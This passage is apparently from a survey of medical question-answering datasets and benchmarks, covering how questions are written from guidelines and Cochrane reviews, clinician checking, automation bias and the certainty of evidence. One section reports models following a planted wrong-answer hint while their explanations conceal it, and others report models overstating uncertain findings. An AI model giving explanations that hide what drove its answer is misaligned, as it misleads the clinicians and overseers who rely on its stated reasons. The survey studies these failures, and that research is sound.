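This pattern suggests that RealMedQA's questions share fewer words with their answers. That could be a strength, because a clinician who doesn't know the answer won't use its vocabulary. But the overlap could also be lower because a recommendation is often a single sentence, while an abstract is a long paragraph with many more chances to repeat a word from the question, and because some of the questions are vague. In one pair that Kell and colleagues drew from RealMedQA, the question is what to consider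 when revising "the management programme for a child or adolescent". The answer, from a guideline on spasticity (a kind of muscle stiffness), is to think about reducing or stopping oral diazepam or baclofen if side effects occur. The question mentions neither the condition nor the drugs. No search engine or doctor could get from it to that recommendation, so a system's failure to match the two is weak evidence of a fault in the system.

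Modern systems do much better on guideline questions. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 222 questions from subsections of four American guidelines and tested whether different methods could find the source subsection for each question. BM25 ranked it in the top five results for 72.5% of questions, and a method based on similarity of meaning did so for 79.7%. Claude Sonnet 5, choosing from short summaries of each section, found it for 93.2% of questions while returning about four sections on average. Even 93.2% may be too low because, as with BioASQ, a system can lose marks for finding an equally good source.

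### Which of the six criteria it meets

Kell and colleagues say RealMedQA satisfies three of their criteria: reliable sources, guidance and rationale. The first two claims are fair, because NICE is among the most reliable sources and its recommendations tell clinicians what to do and for whom. The wording also gives some indication of a recommendation's strength, since NICE generally writes "offer" when it is confident and "consider" when the case is weaker. A test that scored only whether a system found the right recommendation would miss that difference.

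RealMedQA gives only part of the rationale for its answers. The answer and the supporting passage are the same text, so a clinician can check that a system has quoted NICE correctly, but can't see why NICE made the recommendation or how certain the evidence was.

The dataset doesn't meet the other three. All its recommendations come from one national body, and the question-recommendation pairs don't record where the clinician works or what is available there. Each question has only one recommendation, so sources never conflict. Every ideal question has an answer by definition, so a system isn't penalized for never abstaining. A recommendation may apply only to certain groups, but the questions don't come with a patient, so they can't test whether a system takes this into account.

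Some of the rejected pairs could have tested whether a system can recognise when a passage is on the right topic but doesn't answer the question. In these pairs, the question is plausible but the recommendation doesn't answer it at all. The checkers found either 228 or 21 such pairs, depending on how one reads the ambiguous table. Another NICE recommendation might still answer these questions.

The answers also go out of date. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a new set of 160 expert-reviewed questions on European heart guidelines, built partly because no published dataset covered the latest versions. Half the questions come from a 2025 guideline on heart valve disease. Ten come from a 2021 guideline on prevention that was probably in models' training data, and were included to help show when a system is answering from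 memory.

### Newer models as question writers

The closest successor to RealMedQA is *Building a Silver-Standard Dataset from NICE Guidelines for Clinical LLMs* (2025), by Ding, Zhang and colleagues, a different group. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to pick ten specific recommendations from each of ten guidelines, mostly from NICE. For each recommendation, the model wrote five short patient scenarios, each with a question that the recommendation would answer, making about 500 items. The paper at one point reports extracting 522 recommendations, but its method yields about 100, each used five times. *SafeLLM* (2026) has since reused the approach with another model.

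The scenarios add the patients that RealMedQA lacks, but all five patients for a recommendation have the same correct answer. The dataset can therefore test whether a system recognises when a recommendation applies. To test whether it notices when one doesn't, a builder would have to change a detail, such as the patient's kidney function, so that the right answer changed too.

The scoring has a similar weakness, because a low score can mean either a clinical mistake or just a long answer. Ding and colleagues told each system to copy the exact words of the guideline, then measured how much of the text matched. Their clinical expert reviewed the worst answers from the top two models and found that some gave the wrong recommendation, while others gave the right one among a lot of extra text.

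It is hard to say how much better current models are at writing questions, because each group asked its checkers something different.

| Dataset | Question writer | Checkers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMedQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Students, one per pair | 13% ideal |
| Ding and colleagues | o4-mini | One expert, 150 items | Scenarios judged realistic; no failure rate given |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Two clinical professionals, on an earlier set of 135 | One approved all 135, the other 130 |
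| Cahoon and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fifteen physicians, two per item | 508 of 675 kept (75%) |

Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect approval of their questions, but one asks how to categorise blood pressure "to effectively prevent and treat high blood pressure according to the 2025 AHA guidelines". A busy doctor would be unlikely to put it that way, and RealMedQA's checkers might well have marked it down.

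In the study by Cahoon and colleagues, physicians judged 83.7% of the questions clinically relevant but only 73.3% naturally phrased, even though the model had already rewritten each one to sound more natural. The study's 75% yield is generous because an item could be kept if just one of its two reviewers found no fault with the answer, but it is still far above 13%. At that yield, checks at RealMedQA's price of $1.21 each would cost about $1.61 per good pair, although two physicians would charge more than one student.

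Some dataset builders now use a second model to hide the link between question and source. For *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 work backwards from published reports of unusual cases to write questions. Claude 4 Opus then changed details such as the patient's age, swapped medical terms for synonyms and added unrelated illnesses, without changing the correct answer. Eight physicians rated the results from 1 to 5, and the dataset keeps only the 639 pairs rated 4 or 5. The changes make it harder to find the source by matching words, but the reference answer is still what one team did for one patient, which is much weaker evidence than a NICE recommendation. In *SentryLine* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 writes question-answer pairs from cancer guidelines and a model expands each into a three-turn conversation, but clinical annotators supply the reference answers for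 the 105 test conversations.

*MedArena* (2026) collected clinicians' own queries to language models and found that about a third concerned medical knowledge and evidence, another third treatment and guidelines, and about a fifth cases and diagnoses. Others asked for help with paperwork or with explaining a condition to a patient. Even with better-written questions, a dataset built from guideline recommendations would cover the treatment questions well but most of the others poorly. Feng and colleagues argue that invented questions also tend to oversimplify the clinical situation.

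Their own 620 questions avoid some of this, although they removed identifying details and reworded the queries before releasing them. The questions come with physicians' preferences between competing answers rather than an agreed correct answer. Somebody would have to search and appraise the research for each question to supply one. Kell and colleagues avoided that work by starting from NICE recommendations.

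## Explanations drafted by models and checked by clinicians

RealMedQA records what NICE recommends but not why. To test a system's explanations, a dataset must include reference explanations to compare them with. Its builders can copy a passage from the source, ask a clinician to write an explanation, or have a language model write one for clinicians to approve.

An explanation copied from a source is the easiest kind to verify, because a tester can compare it with the passage a system cites and judge whether either supports the answer. But it leaves out the reasoning that applies the passage to a particular patient, such as why a general warning about kidney function rules out a drug for her.

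*Automating expert level medical reasoning evaluation* presents MedThink-Bench, 500 difficult questions for which expert clinicians wrote step-by-step explanations. A language model uses these explanations to judge the reasoning of the system being tested. A system can lose marks for skipping a step the expert thought necessary, even if its final answer is right. It may also lose marks for sound reasoning that differs from the expert's.

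An approved draft is weaker evidence than an explanation a clinician wrote herself, though the two may look the same. Approval shows that a clinician read the draft and found nothing bad enough to change. If she had written the explanation herself, she might have mentioned a risk that the model left out.

None of these rationales can show how a system reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. A model can give medically sound reasons that played no part in its choice.

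### 31,247 explanations from DeepSeek-R1

Ding, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Human-Verified Clinical Reasoning Dataset via a Human-LLM Hybrid Pipeline*, had a model write explanations and had clinicians read all of them. (This is a different group from the Ding and colleagues who built the NICE scenarios.) They began with 3,621 multiple-choice questions from Chinese medical exams. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, explained why each option was right or wrong, then turned the explanations into new questions. For example, an explanation of when to use a drug could become a question about when to avoid it. The model answered and explained the new questions too, which made the set ten times larger.

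Physicians and advanced trainees reviewed every pair for relevance, correctness and completeness, and passed or failed it. DeepSeek-R1 then answered the remaining questions again, without seeing the edited explanations, and had up to five attempts at each. Questions it got wrong all five times went to an expert panel. At least two licensed experts scored each of these explanations from 0 to 2 on medical correctness, reasoning structure, sufficiency of information, clarity of terminology and clinical usefulness. Finally, at least two experts had to agree on the answer and wording of every question in the dataset.

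| Stage | Items |
|---|---|
| Drafted by DeepSeek-R1 | 36,213 |
| Passed the first human review | 34,062 |
| Failed all five re-answers | 1,991 |
| Explanations finalised | 32,071 |
| Of these, left unchanged by experts | 25,989 (81%) |
| Edited | 5,258 (16%) |
| Discarded | 824 (3%) |

The unchanged and edited explanations total 31,247, the size given in the paper's abstract. The paper's 6.4% figure for failures is their share of this total. They are 5.8% of the 34,062 questions that passed the first review.

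It is unclear what happened to the questions that failed. Ding, Bian and colleagues describe the panel as a way to repair such questions instead of dropping them, but 34,062 minus 1,991 is exactly 32,071, which suggests that they dropped them all. That would be a loss, because these questions tended to involve subtle distinctions or specialised knowledge.

The re-answering step is also a weak filter. On a question with four options, someone guessing at random has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five tries (1 − 0.75⁵). DeepSeek-R1 had also supplied the original answer to most of the questions, so a mistake that the reviewers missed could pass the filter if the model repeated it.

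The rubric is less informative than it could be. The methods section describes applying it to the questions that failed five times, but the results section presents it as a score for the whole dataset. The scores appear only in a chart, and the text mentions just one weakness, in sufficiency of information. The introduction also says experiments will show that models learn more from this dataset than from unvalidated explanations, but the section for those results is empty.

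The amount of human reading is still impressive, with one review of each draft and two expert reviews of each finalised explanation adding up to more than 100,000 readings. The paper doesn't report how many errors the readers caught. It reports 100% consensus, but this was guaranteed because the team removed or replaced any question on which experts couldn't agree.

### 18,569 question-answer pairs in psychiatry

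In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) had experts read far less but gave them something to check against. GPT-5 received 4,474 psychiatry publications, ranging from practice guidelines to case reports, and wrote four-option questions with answers and explanations of up to 100 words. The prompt called for three questions per article, or at most 13,422 in total. The pairs beyond that number are presumably the variants of these questions that GPT-5 wrote to illustrate particular scoring criteria.

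Five experts compared a random 10% of the pairs with the source evidence and agreed on a verdict for each. They accepted 1,543 of 1,857 (83.1%). The paper doesn't mention removing the 314 they rejected, and all 18,569 pairs went into training. If the unchecked pairs were of similar quality, about 2,800 of them would also be unacceptable.

DeepSeek-R1's explanations had a much higher pass rate, with 94% passing the first review. They may well be better, because explaining an exam question is probably easier than turning a research article into one. But the pass rate could also be higher because the exam reviewers missed more errors. They relied on their own knowledge and current guidelines, and had no source article to check each draft against.

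Lin and colleagues built their dataset to train a grading model, not to test systems. The grader, trained on thousands of model-written examples, scores answers for clinical accuracy, clarity and organisation, and its scores then guide the training of other models. To check the grader, three clinicians compared 521 pairs of answers. Where both the grader and the clinicians preferred one answer, they agreed on all 152 pairs for clarity and 70 of 72 for organisation, but on only 147 of 205 (71.7%) for accuracy. Choosing at random would produce agreement about half the time.

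The effect also appears in a model trained with this grader. It got more questions right overall than the untrained version, but it got some wrong that the untrained version had answered correctly. On those questions, the clinicians rated its explanations less accurate but clearer and better organised than the untrained version's.

### Reasons that had no effect on the answer

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' stated reasons influence their answers. They gave 100 MedQA questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each step in a model's explanation, they blanked out the matching part of the question and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. This doesn't prove that the other 90% of the steps were irrelevant, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and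 a model can reach the same answer without one of them.

The results of their other main experiment are harder to dismiss. They added a line to each question naming a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. When Claude chose it, its explanation mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. A physician reading ChatGPT's or Gemini's explanations would usually have seen a medical argument with no sign of the hint.

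Keeping only correct answers doesn't ensure that their explanations are faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that explanations for correct answers are often less faithful than those for incorrect ones, possibly because a model that can already answer the question doesn't rely on the explanation it writes.

An explanation can be medically sound even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, so the 31,247 approved explanations can still serve as reference texts. But a system that produces a similar explanation may not have used those reasons to reach its answer. To check, a tester would have to change the finding on which the explanation depends and see whether the answer changes too.

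### How many errors clinicians catch

The closest evidence on checking comes from clinicians who reviewed other kinds of drafts. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with them adequately, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Three-quarters of the physicians nevertheless considered the drafts safe.

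Light editing is poor evidence that a draft is good. At NYU Langone, residents changed less in AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays than in those written by physicians, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The same doubt applies to the 81% of DeepSeek-R1's explanations that experts left unchanged.

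Clinicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points.

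Fluent writing may not be the main reason people accept a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no study that had directly tested whether confident prose makes people more likely to accept errors. It describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a suggested category, which they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were categories rather than prose, so people can defer to a machine without being persuaded by its writing.

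People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and junior trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. Both findings matter for a dataset whose first reviewers included trainees.

Some studies are more encouraging. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), physicians looking for errors in clinical notes consistently flagged subtle inconsistencies that models often missed. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors in India praised drafted answers about cataract surgery as well written, but corrected fasting instructions that suited general anaesthesia rather than the local anaesthesia their patients would have. Doctors' praise and corrections don't show how many errors they missed.

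Combining several opinions also helps. Chanda and colleagues had three physicians judge CORA's citations on 192 dermatology questions. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them thought a citation supported the answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Still, 7% of the answers that looked well supported were wrong.

Dataset builders could test how reliably clinicians check explanations by planting some with known errors among those they review. They would also need to include the correct version of each, because a clinician who rejected every explanation would catch all the errors. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) proposes this kind of paired test for models that check clinical notes, and it would work equally well for people. Neither dataset's paper reports planting errors.

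### Marking models against DeepSeek's prose

Experts left 83% of the 31,247 explanations exactly as DeepSeek-R1 wrote them. If a tester scores systems by how closely their explanations match these, a system that writes like DeepSeek-R1 will have an advantage over one that makes the same medical points differently. Ding, Bian and colleagues acknowledge that using a single model may have biased the style and choice of topics. They suggest using several models but don't measure the bias.

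The re-answering step may have given DeepSeek-R1 another advantage over other models. If the team did drop the questions that DeepSeek-R1 failed five times, it answered every remaining question correctly at least once. Scoring separate medical facts, each linked to a source passage, would reduce the reward for similar wording, but it wouldn't restore the missing questions.

### Whether experts could write the explanations

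Ding, Bian and colleagues say that producing such a dataset by hand would have taken experts "an immense effort", and they are right. At 15 minutes per explanation, writing 31,247 of them would take about 7,800 hours. But 100,000 readings at two minutes each come to more than 3,300 hours, so on these rough guesses, using the model saves only a little over half the work.

Drafts that need a lot of correction could save no time. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 messages between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The researchers found that editing an AI draft can take longer than writing the reply from scratch, according to C4TBH's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*. The drafts often contained errors and irrelevant details, or failed to ask a necessary follow-up question. Exam explanations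 should need less editing, because the question contains all the facts about the patient.

Dataset builders can also restrict what the model argues. *MedReason* has 32,682 question-answer pairs whose explanations follow links in a knowledge graph, a database of connected medical facts. Each step can be checked against the graph, but the facts may not be the ones that matter for the patient.

The reply is much stronger for training than for testing. Training a model may take tens of thousands of explanations and can tolerate some bad ones, but a test can be far smaller. On a test of 500 questions, the size of MedThink-Bench, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Experts could write 500 explanations in roughly 125 hours, at the same 15 minutes each. A second group could write their own in another 125 hours without seeing the first set, which would show how often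 two competent clinicians give different reasons for the same answer.

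## MedEvidence: questions labelled with the certainty of the evidence

Systematic reviewers usually record how strong the research behind an answer is, which clinicians can leave out even when they agree on the reasons for it. Cochrane, an international non-profit whose 30,000 volunteers write systematic reviews in a standard format, publishes GRADE certainty ratings with many of its findings. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), Polzak, Lozano and colleagues at Stanford turned 100 Cochrane reviews into MedEvidence, a dataset of 284 questions. Each question comes with the reviewers' conclusion as the reference answer, the studies behind it, and a certainty rating if the reviewers gave one.

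A system must read studies from a review and reach the reviewers' conclusion without seeing the review itself. This means MedEvidence, unlike PubMedQA and RealMedQA, can test whether a system can weigh several studies against each other.

### How a review becomes a question

The Stanford team worked in four stages:

1. Choosing reviews. They started with 6,709 Cochrane publications from January 2014 to April 2024. They dropped reviews that had found no studies, and kept those with at most 12 included studies, all of which had at least an abstract in PubMed.
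2. Writing questions. Annotators looked in each review's abstract for statements that compared a treatment with a control. They rewrote each statement to a template: is the outcome higher, lower or the same with treatment A as with treatment B?
3. Finding the studies. A Cochrane review lists the studies behind each pooled estimate and the weight each one carried. Annotators used these lists to collect the right articles.
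4. Checking that the question was answerable. A study counted as usable if the available text gave numbers for both groups and some statistical detail about the difference between them. Usable studies had to carry at least 75% of the total weight.

A study's weight depends largely on the precision of its result, so big trials usually get more weight. One of the reviews pooled two trials of a cholera vaccine, with weights of 50.8% and 49.2%. If either article had left out its numbers, the annotators would have discarded the question. With three studies weighted 50%, 30% and 20%, they would keep the question if only the 20% study left out its numbers, but discard it if either of the others did.

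Even so, a system may be missing up to a quarter of the evidence. It also has less information about most studies than the reviewers did, because only 114 of the 329 articles come with their full text. The other 215 come with only the abstract, so, as with BioASQ, the system may lack the details needed to judge a trial's risk of bias.

The limit of 12 studies kept the work manageable, but it excluded the most heavily researched questions, where a system would have the most results to reconcile. The three annotators had between one and five years of graduate education, and the paper doesn't describe them as clinicians. Each question took about 20 minutes, or roughly 95 hours for the whole dataset. A systematic review takes 67 weeks on average, so this is very little time for answers of this quality. But the paper doesn't report how often two annotators would have chosen the same answer for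 the same conclusion.

### Five possible answers

| Answer | When annotators chose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Reviewers reported an increase, with or without a qualifier such as "may" | Pain relief after 48 hours with anti-inflammatory drugs, compared with placebo |
| Lower | Reviewers reported a decrease, with or without a qualifier | Deaths of newborns after cleaning the cord with chlorhexidine, compared with dry care |
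| No difference | Reviewers reported no difference, or no significant difference | Fluid-filled cysts after surgery with a drain, compared with no drain |
| Uncertain effect | Reviewers analysed data but were too unsure to draw a conclusion | Coronavirus infections when school contacts test daily, compared with isolating |
| Insufficient data | No study measured the outcome for this comparison, or none gave enough data to analyse | Quality of life after at least 12 weeks of computerised cognitive training, compared with none |

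"Uncertain effect" means that the results of a relevant study were too weak to settle the question. In the school example, a trial had compared the two policies, but many staff test results were missing and the margin of error included both benefit and harm. "Insufficient data" usually means that nobody measured the outcome. The three studies supplied for the cognitive training question measured memory, attention and walking, but not quality of life. A system has to detect that the outcome is missing to answer correctly, and only 3 of the 24 models tested did so.

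The answers in MedEvidence leave out much of the reviewers' uncertainty. Cochrane reviewers generally write that a treatment "probably" has an effect when the certainty is moderate and that it "may" have one when the certainty is low. In MedEvidence, "reduces" and "may reduce" both become "lower". The certainty rating preserves the distinction, but Polzak and colleagues don't ask the system for it. They score only the direction of the effect and use the ratings to sort the results afterwards.

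MedEvidence also excludes conclusions in which reviewers reported a difference but were very uncertain about it, because these could fit two answers. This makes the scoring less ambiguous but removes some of the cases in which a clinician most needs a warning.

A result of "no significant difference" can come from a huge trial that rules out any worthwhile benefit or from a tiny one that rules out almost nothing. In the second case, "uncertain effect" would describe the evidence better. Polzak and colleagues found that the better models most often confused the answers "no difference" and "uncertain effect".

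### A question about preventing strokes

Polzak and colleagues' sample question is about the choice between two treatments for people with a small hole between the upper chambers of the heart, which can let a blood clot through to the brain. A doctor can close the hole with a device threaded through a vein, or prescribe drugs that make clots less likely.

| Field | Entry | Comment |
|---|---|---|
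| Question | Does closing the hole prevent strokes better than drugs, worse or equally well? (reworded) | The original doesn't mention which patients it concerns |
| Answer | No difference | The reviewers' conclusion |
| Sources | Three trials | Listed by PubMed number |
| Review | Cochrane, 2015 | Gives a date to the answer |
| Evidence certainty | Not available | The annotators found no rating |
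| Full text needed | No | The abstracts contain enough numbers |
| Source concordance | 1.0 | Each trial, read alone, leads to the same answer |
| Specialty | Surgery | Assigned by a language model |

Sixteen of the 24 models answered correctly. DeepSeek V3, the best model overall, answered "uncertain effect". Its explanation was that two trials had found no significant difference, and that the third had found one only when the researchers grouped patients by the treatment they received (P = 0.007), not by the treatment they were assigned (P = 0.08). Polzak and colleagues attribute this answer to overthinking. Systematic reviewers normally rely on the analysis by assigned treatment, because patients who switch treatment may differ from those who don't.

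By that standard DeepSeek V3 was wrong, but its doubts were reasonable. In 2017, new trials and longer follow-up found fewer repeat strokes after closure in carefully selected patients. "No difference" is a fair summary of the three trials in the dataset but a poor guide to treatment today, so a system that answered from up-to-date knowledge would be marked wrong.

### The results in 2025

DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. With 284 questions, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the two are effectively tied. Always answering "no difference" would score about 33%. For 53 questions, no model matched the reviewers.

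Some of the errors were only in formatting. A program marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched one of the five options, so DeepSeek V3 lost the mark on the question about cleaning the cord because it had put the correct answer, "lower", in bold. Eight of the models gave a valid option less than 60% of the time, and one never did. But formatting explains only part of the low scores, since on average only 58% of the valid answers were correct.

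Models did best when the answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose. They also did better as the certainty of the evidence rose. These two results overlap, because "uncertain effect" is mostly the answer when certainty is very low. A model that never chose "uncertain effect" would therefore do worse on low-certainty questions even if study quality had no influence on its answers. Comparing accuracy at each certainty level using only questions whose answer is "lower" could separate this effect from the influence of study quality, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

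### How to label a conflict between studies

MedEvidence also gives each question a source concordance score, which is the share of its studies that lead to the review's answer when read alone. This score brings MedEvidence closer than the other datasets described so far to meeting Kell and colleagues' request for real conflicting answers. DeepSeek V3 got 92.45% of the questions right when all the studies agreed with the review, and 41.21% when none did.

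Part of that gap arises because DeepSeek V3 also produced the concordance scores. It answered the question from each study alone, and the study counted as agreeing if that answer matched the review's. On a question with only one study, concordance therefore measures almost the same thing as DeepSeek V3's accuracy, since a correct reading of the study gives full concordance and probably a correct final answer. A misreading makes the dataset record a disagreement that may not exist. On the school testing question, for example, DeepSeek V3 reported the result for infections with symptoms, when the question was about all infections.

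Polzak and colleagues found the same upward trend in other models, so DeepSeek V3's double role can't fully explain it. But the same studies tend to be hard for different models.

Even if every study were read correctly, this label would be limited because it compares each study with the review, not with the other studies. Two studies that agree with each other but not with the reviewers score zero. The label also ignores the size of an effect. In the cholera review, one trial found that the vaccine cut cases by 76% and the other by 45%. Both results count as "lower", so concordance would be 1.0. But they differ by far more than chance would explain, which may be why the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate and the certainty of the vaccine's one-year and five-year results as high.

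Cochrane reviews usually list each study's estimate and margin of error, along with a measure of how much the results vary. Dataset builders could make a better label simply by copying these numbers and using them to record whether the studies' results differ in the direction of the effect or only in its size. They wouldn't need a language model to judge anything, and the label wouldn't favour or penalise any model under test.

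### Do models lack scepticism?

Polzak and colleagues conclude that all the models lacked scientific scepticism toward low-quality findings. Their strongest evidence is that the models rarely chose "uncertain effect". The accuracy figures are weaker evidence, because scepticism can also lower a system's score. If reviewers wrote that a treatment "may reduce" deaths, a system that replied "uncertain effect" would be marked wrong for being too cautious. DeepSeek V3 made this kind of mistake on the questions about stroke and surgical drains.

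They also told the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence. This didn't remove the link between certainty and accuracy, and DeepSeek V3's score fell by nearly 20%. But the instructions ranked evidence mainly by study type, which is little help in comparing the quality of several randomised trials. The models also had to summarise each article and answer from the summaries, so they may have lost useful details.

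Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested scepticism more directly. They took 203 MedEvidence questions with clear answers and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the studies, with a made-up word, an unsuitable drug, a household object or a poison. A model might therefore read a trial report on the benefits of heroin or a SIM card. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly accepted the results. One model set out to calculate how many more patients had started HIV treatment in the "ladder" group. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, no model's use of "uncertain" rose by more than 13 percentage points on average.

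In *MedMeta* (2026), Ha, Favre and Portet reversed the studies' findings instead. They gave seven models the abstracts behind 81 published meta-analyses (reviews that pool results statistically) and asked for a conclusion. The best model scored about 3.2 out of 5 with the real abstracts, and every model scored close to 1 with the reversed ones.

Both experiments show that models favour the text they are given over what they learned in training. They provide less evidence about whether models can spot a badly run trial. The heroin studies described sound methods, and a careful reviewer given only reversed abstracts on an unfamiliar topic would also reach the wrong conclusion. A better test would keep the treatment and results the same, change one feature of the study, for example by cutting the number of patients from 2,000 to 40 or removing the random assignment, and check whether the system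 becomes less confident, as a sceptical one should.

### Newer models and the wording of uncertainty

None of these later papers reports how the leading models of late 2026 do on the original 284 questions. Two newer benchmarks also use Cochrane reviews, but they make systems search for the evidence themselves.

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, ask systems for a written conclusion, split it into single facts and compare these with the review, which the systems can't access. In their September 2026 results, GPT-6.1 Sol led with 0.411 out of 1, while six other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The best score at the benchmark's release was 0.337. Systems also lose marks for true statements that the review doesn't mention, so the top model isn't necessarily wrong 59% of the time. Marking is also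 difficult, and two doctors who judged whether the review supported or contradicted individual facts agreed on only 69% of them. The researchers read 20 logs from an earlier set of models and found mistakes in combining the evidence in 18 of them, such as overstating findings that reviewers had called very uncertain.

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) contains 65 questions written from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. It uses MedEvidence's five answers for the direction of the effect but, unlike MedEvidence, also scores certainty. Four freely downloadable models searched the literature, where they could usually find the review behind the question, and got the direction wrong in 3% to 7% of attempts. They named a certainty level within one step of the reviewers' in at least 96% of attempts, but a system that always answered "moderate" would do so 85% of the time on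 these questions.

The models had more trouble wording the finding to match its certainty. They failed in 19% to 33% of attempts, usually by wording it too strongly. Even when models had read the review, 18% of their answers were worded too strongly. A typical answer gave the certainty as low and then stated flatly that the treatment made little or no difference, which a reader who skipped the rating would take as settled.

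Gumus wrote the scoring criteria alone, and language models applied them. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the criteria and may decide that some of these unqualified statements are acceptable. But MedEvidence also drops the qualifier when it turns "may reduce" into "lower", so a system trained to match its answers could learn to do the same.

Models sometimes understate certainty too. When Gumus hid the reviews from the models and examined 17 failed answers, 10 gave a lower certainty than the reviewers had and only 2 overclaimed. The models had seen less evidence than the reviewers, so their caution was reasonable.

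The evidence is less clear on whether models can rate certainty without a review to copy from. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), Wang and Chen asked GPT-5 about thousands of Cochrane reviews without showing it any studies. It got 67.8% of the answers right but only 38.8% of the evidence ratings, though another model had produced the reference labels. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), Tayebi Arasteh found that 22 open models did no better than chance when asked to grade the evidence for a claim. But about 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, which Tayebi Arasteh ranked against each other by an automated risk-of-bias score. A model shown only a one-sentence claim has little chance of guessing that rank.

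### MedREQAL and HealthFC

Two earlier datasets also take their answers from reviews of the evidence, but neither includes the original studies. Vladika, Schneider and Matthes (2024) built *MedREQAL* by using GPT-3.5 to turn 2,786 Cochrane reviews into questions and to label each conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The system receives only the question, so the dataset tests recall. HealthFC, by the same three researchers, has 750 consumer health claims from a medical fact-checking site. A typical claim is that exercise helps with depression, which *Evaluating Factual Density in Multi-Source RAG* (2026) lists as supported. HealthFC supplies the site's finished analysis as evidence, so a system only has to understand a conclusion the site has already reached.

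MedREQAL is almost ten times the size of MedEvidence, but its labels are less reliable. Two of its authors checked 100 of them and found 92 correct. The most common error was to label a treatment "not enough information" when the reviewers had found, with low certainty, that it didn't work. 74% of the questions have that label, so a system could score 74% by giving that answer every time. The best of the six models tested scored 62%, and GPT-4 scored only 41%, largely because it said that most treatments worked.

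A clinician also can't tell from the label "not enough information" whether nobody has studied a treatment or several trials have left the question open. MedEvidence separates these situations.

Without the studies, it is also unclear which evidence the answer should reflect. Vladika and colleagues describe a Cochrane review that found too little evidence in 2016 but reached a positive verdict in its 2023 update. A model that relies on the 2016 version gives an answer that was once correct but counts as wrong in MedREQAL. MedEvidence avoids this ambiguity by supplying the studies, although its answers can still fall behind current practice, as the stroke question shows.

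## A 2026 benchmark that ties every scoring criterion to a ranked source

MedEvidence links a whole answer to the studies behind it. But a longer answer can contain both right and wrong statements, and scoring them separately requires a rubric criterion for each one. Anyone who doubts the score also needs to see what each criterion is based on. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Med Evidence Bench (MEB), which links criteria to passages in guidelines and other vetted documents. Despite the similar name, MEB is a separate project from MedEvidence.

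### The cases and who wrote them

MEB has 1,536 questions, all in Chinese, at three levels.

| Level | Questions | Criteria | What the system receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | 319 | A multiple-choice question about a recommendation |
| Standardised scenarios | 852 | 3,100 | A short case that states the question and every fact needed |
| Real-world scenarios | 365 | 2,992 | A patient's complete laboratory report, with little background and no stated problem |

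The laboratory reports include results unrelated to the problem. The system has to identify what is wrong before it can apply a guideline.

Fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals built the benchmark. Two set its scope, seven wrote the criteria, three checked the evidence and two settled disputes. The benchmark has 6,411 criteria, an average of about 900 per writer and over 2,000 per checker. A program based on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available language model, helped by comparing each criterion with the source documents and labelling it "verified", "insufficient evidence" or "applicability mismatch". The clinicians reviewed its findings, then revised and resubmitted their work until every criterion passed.

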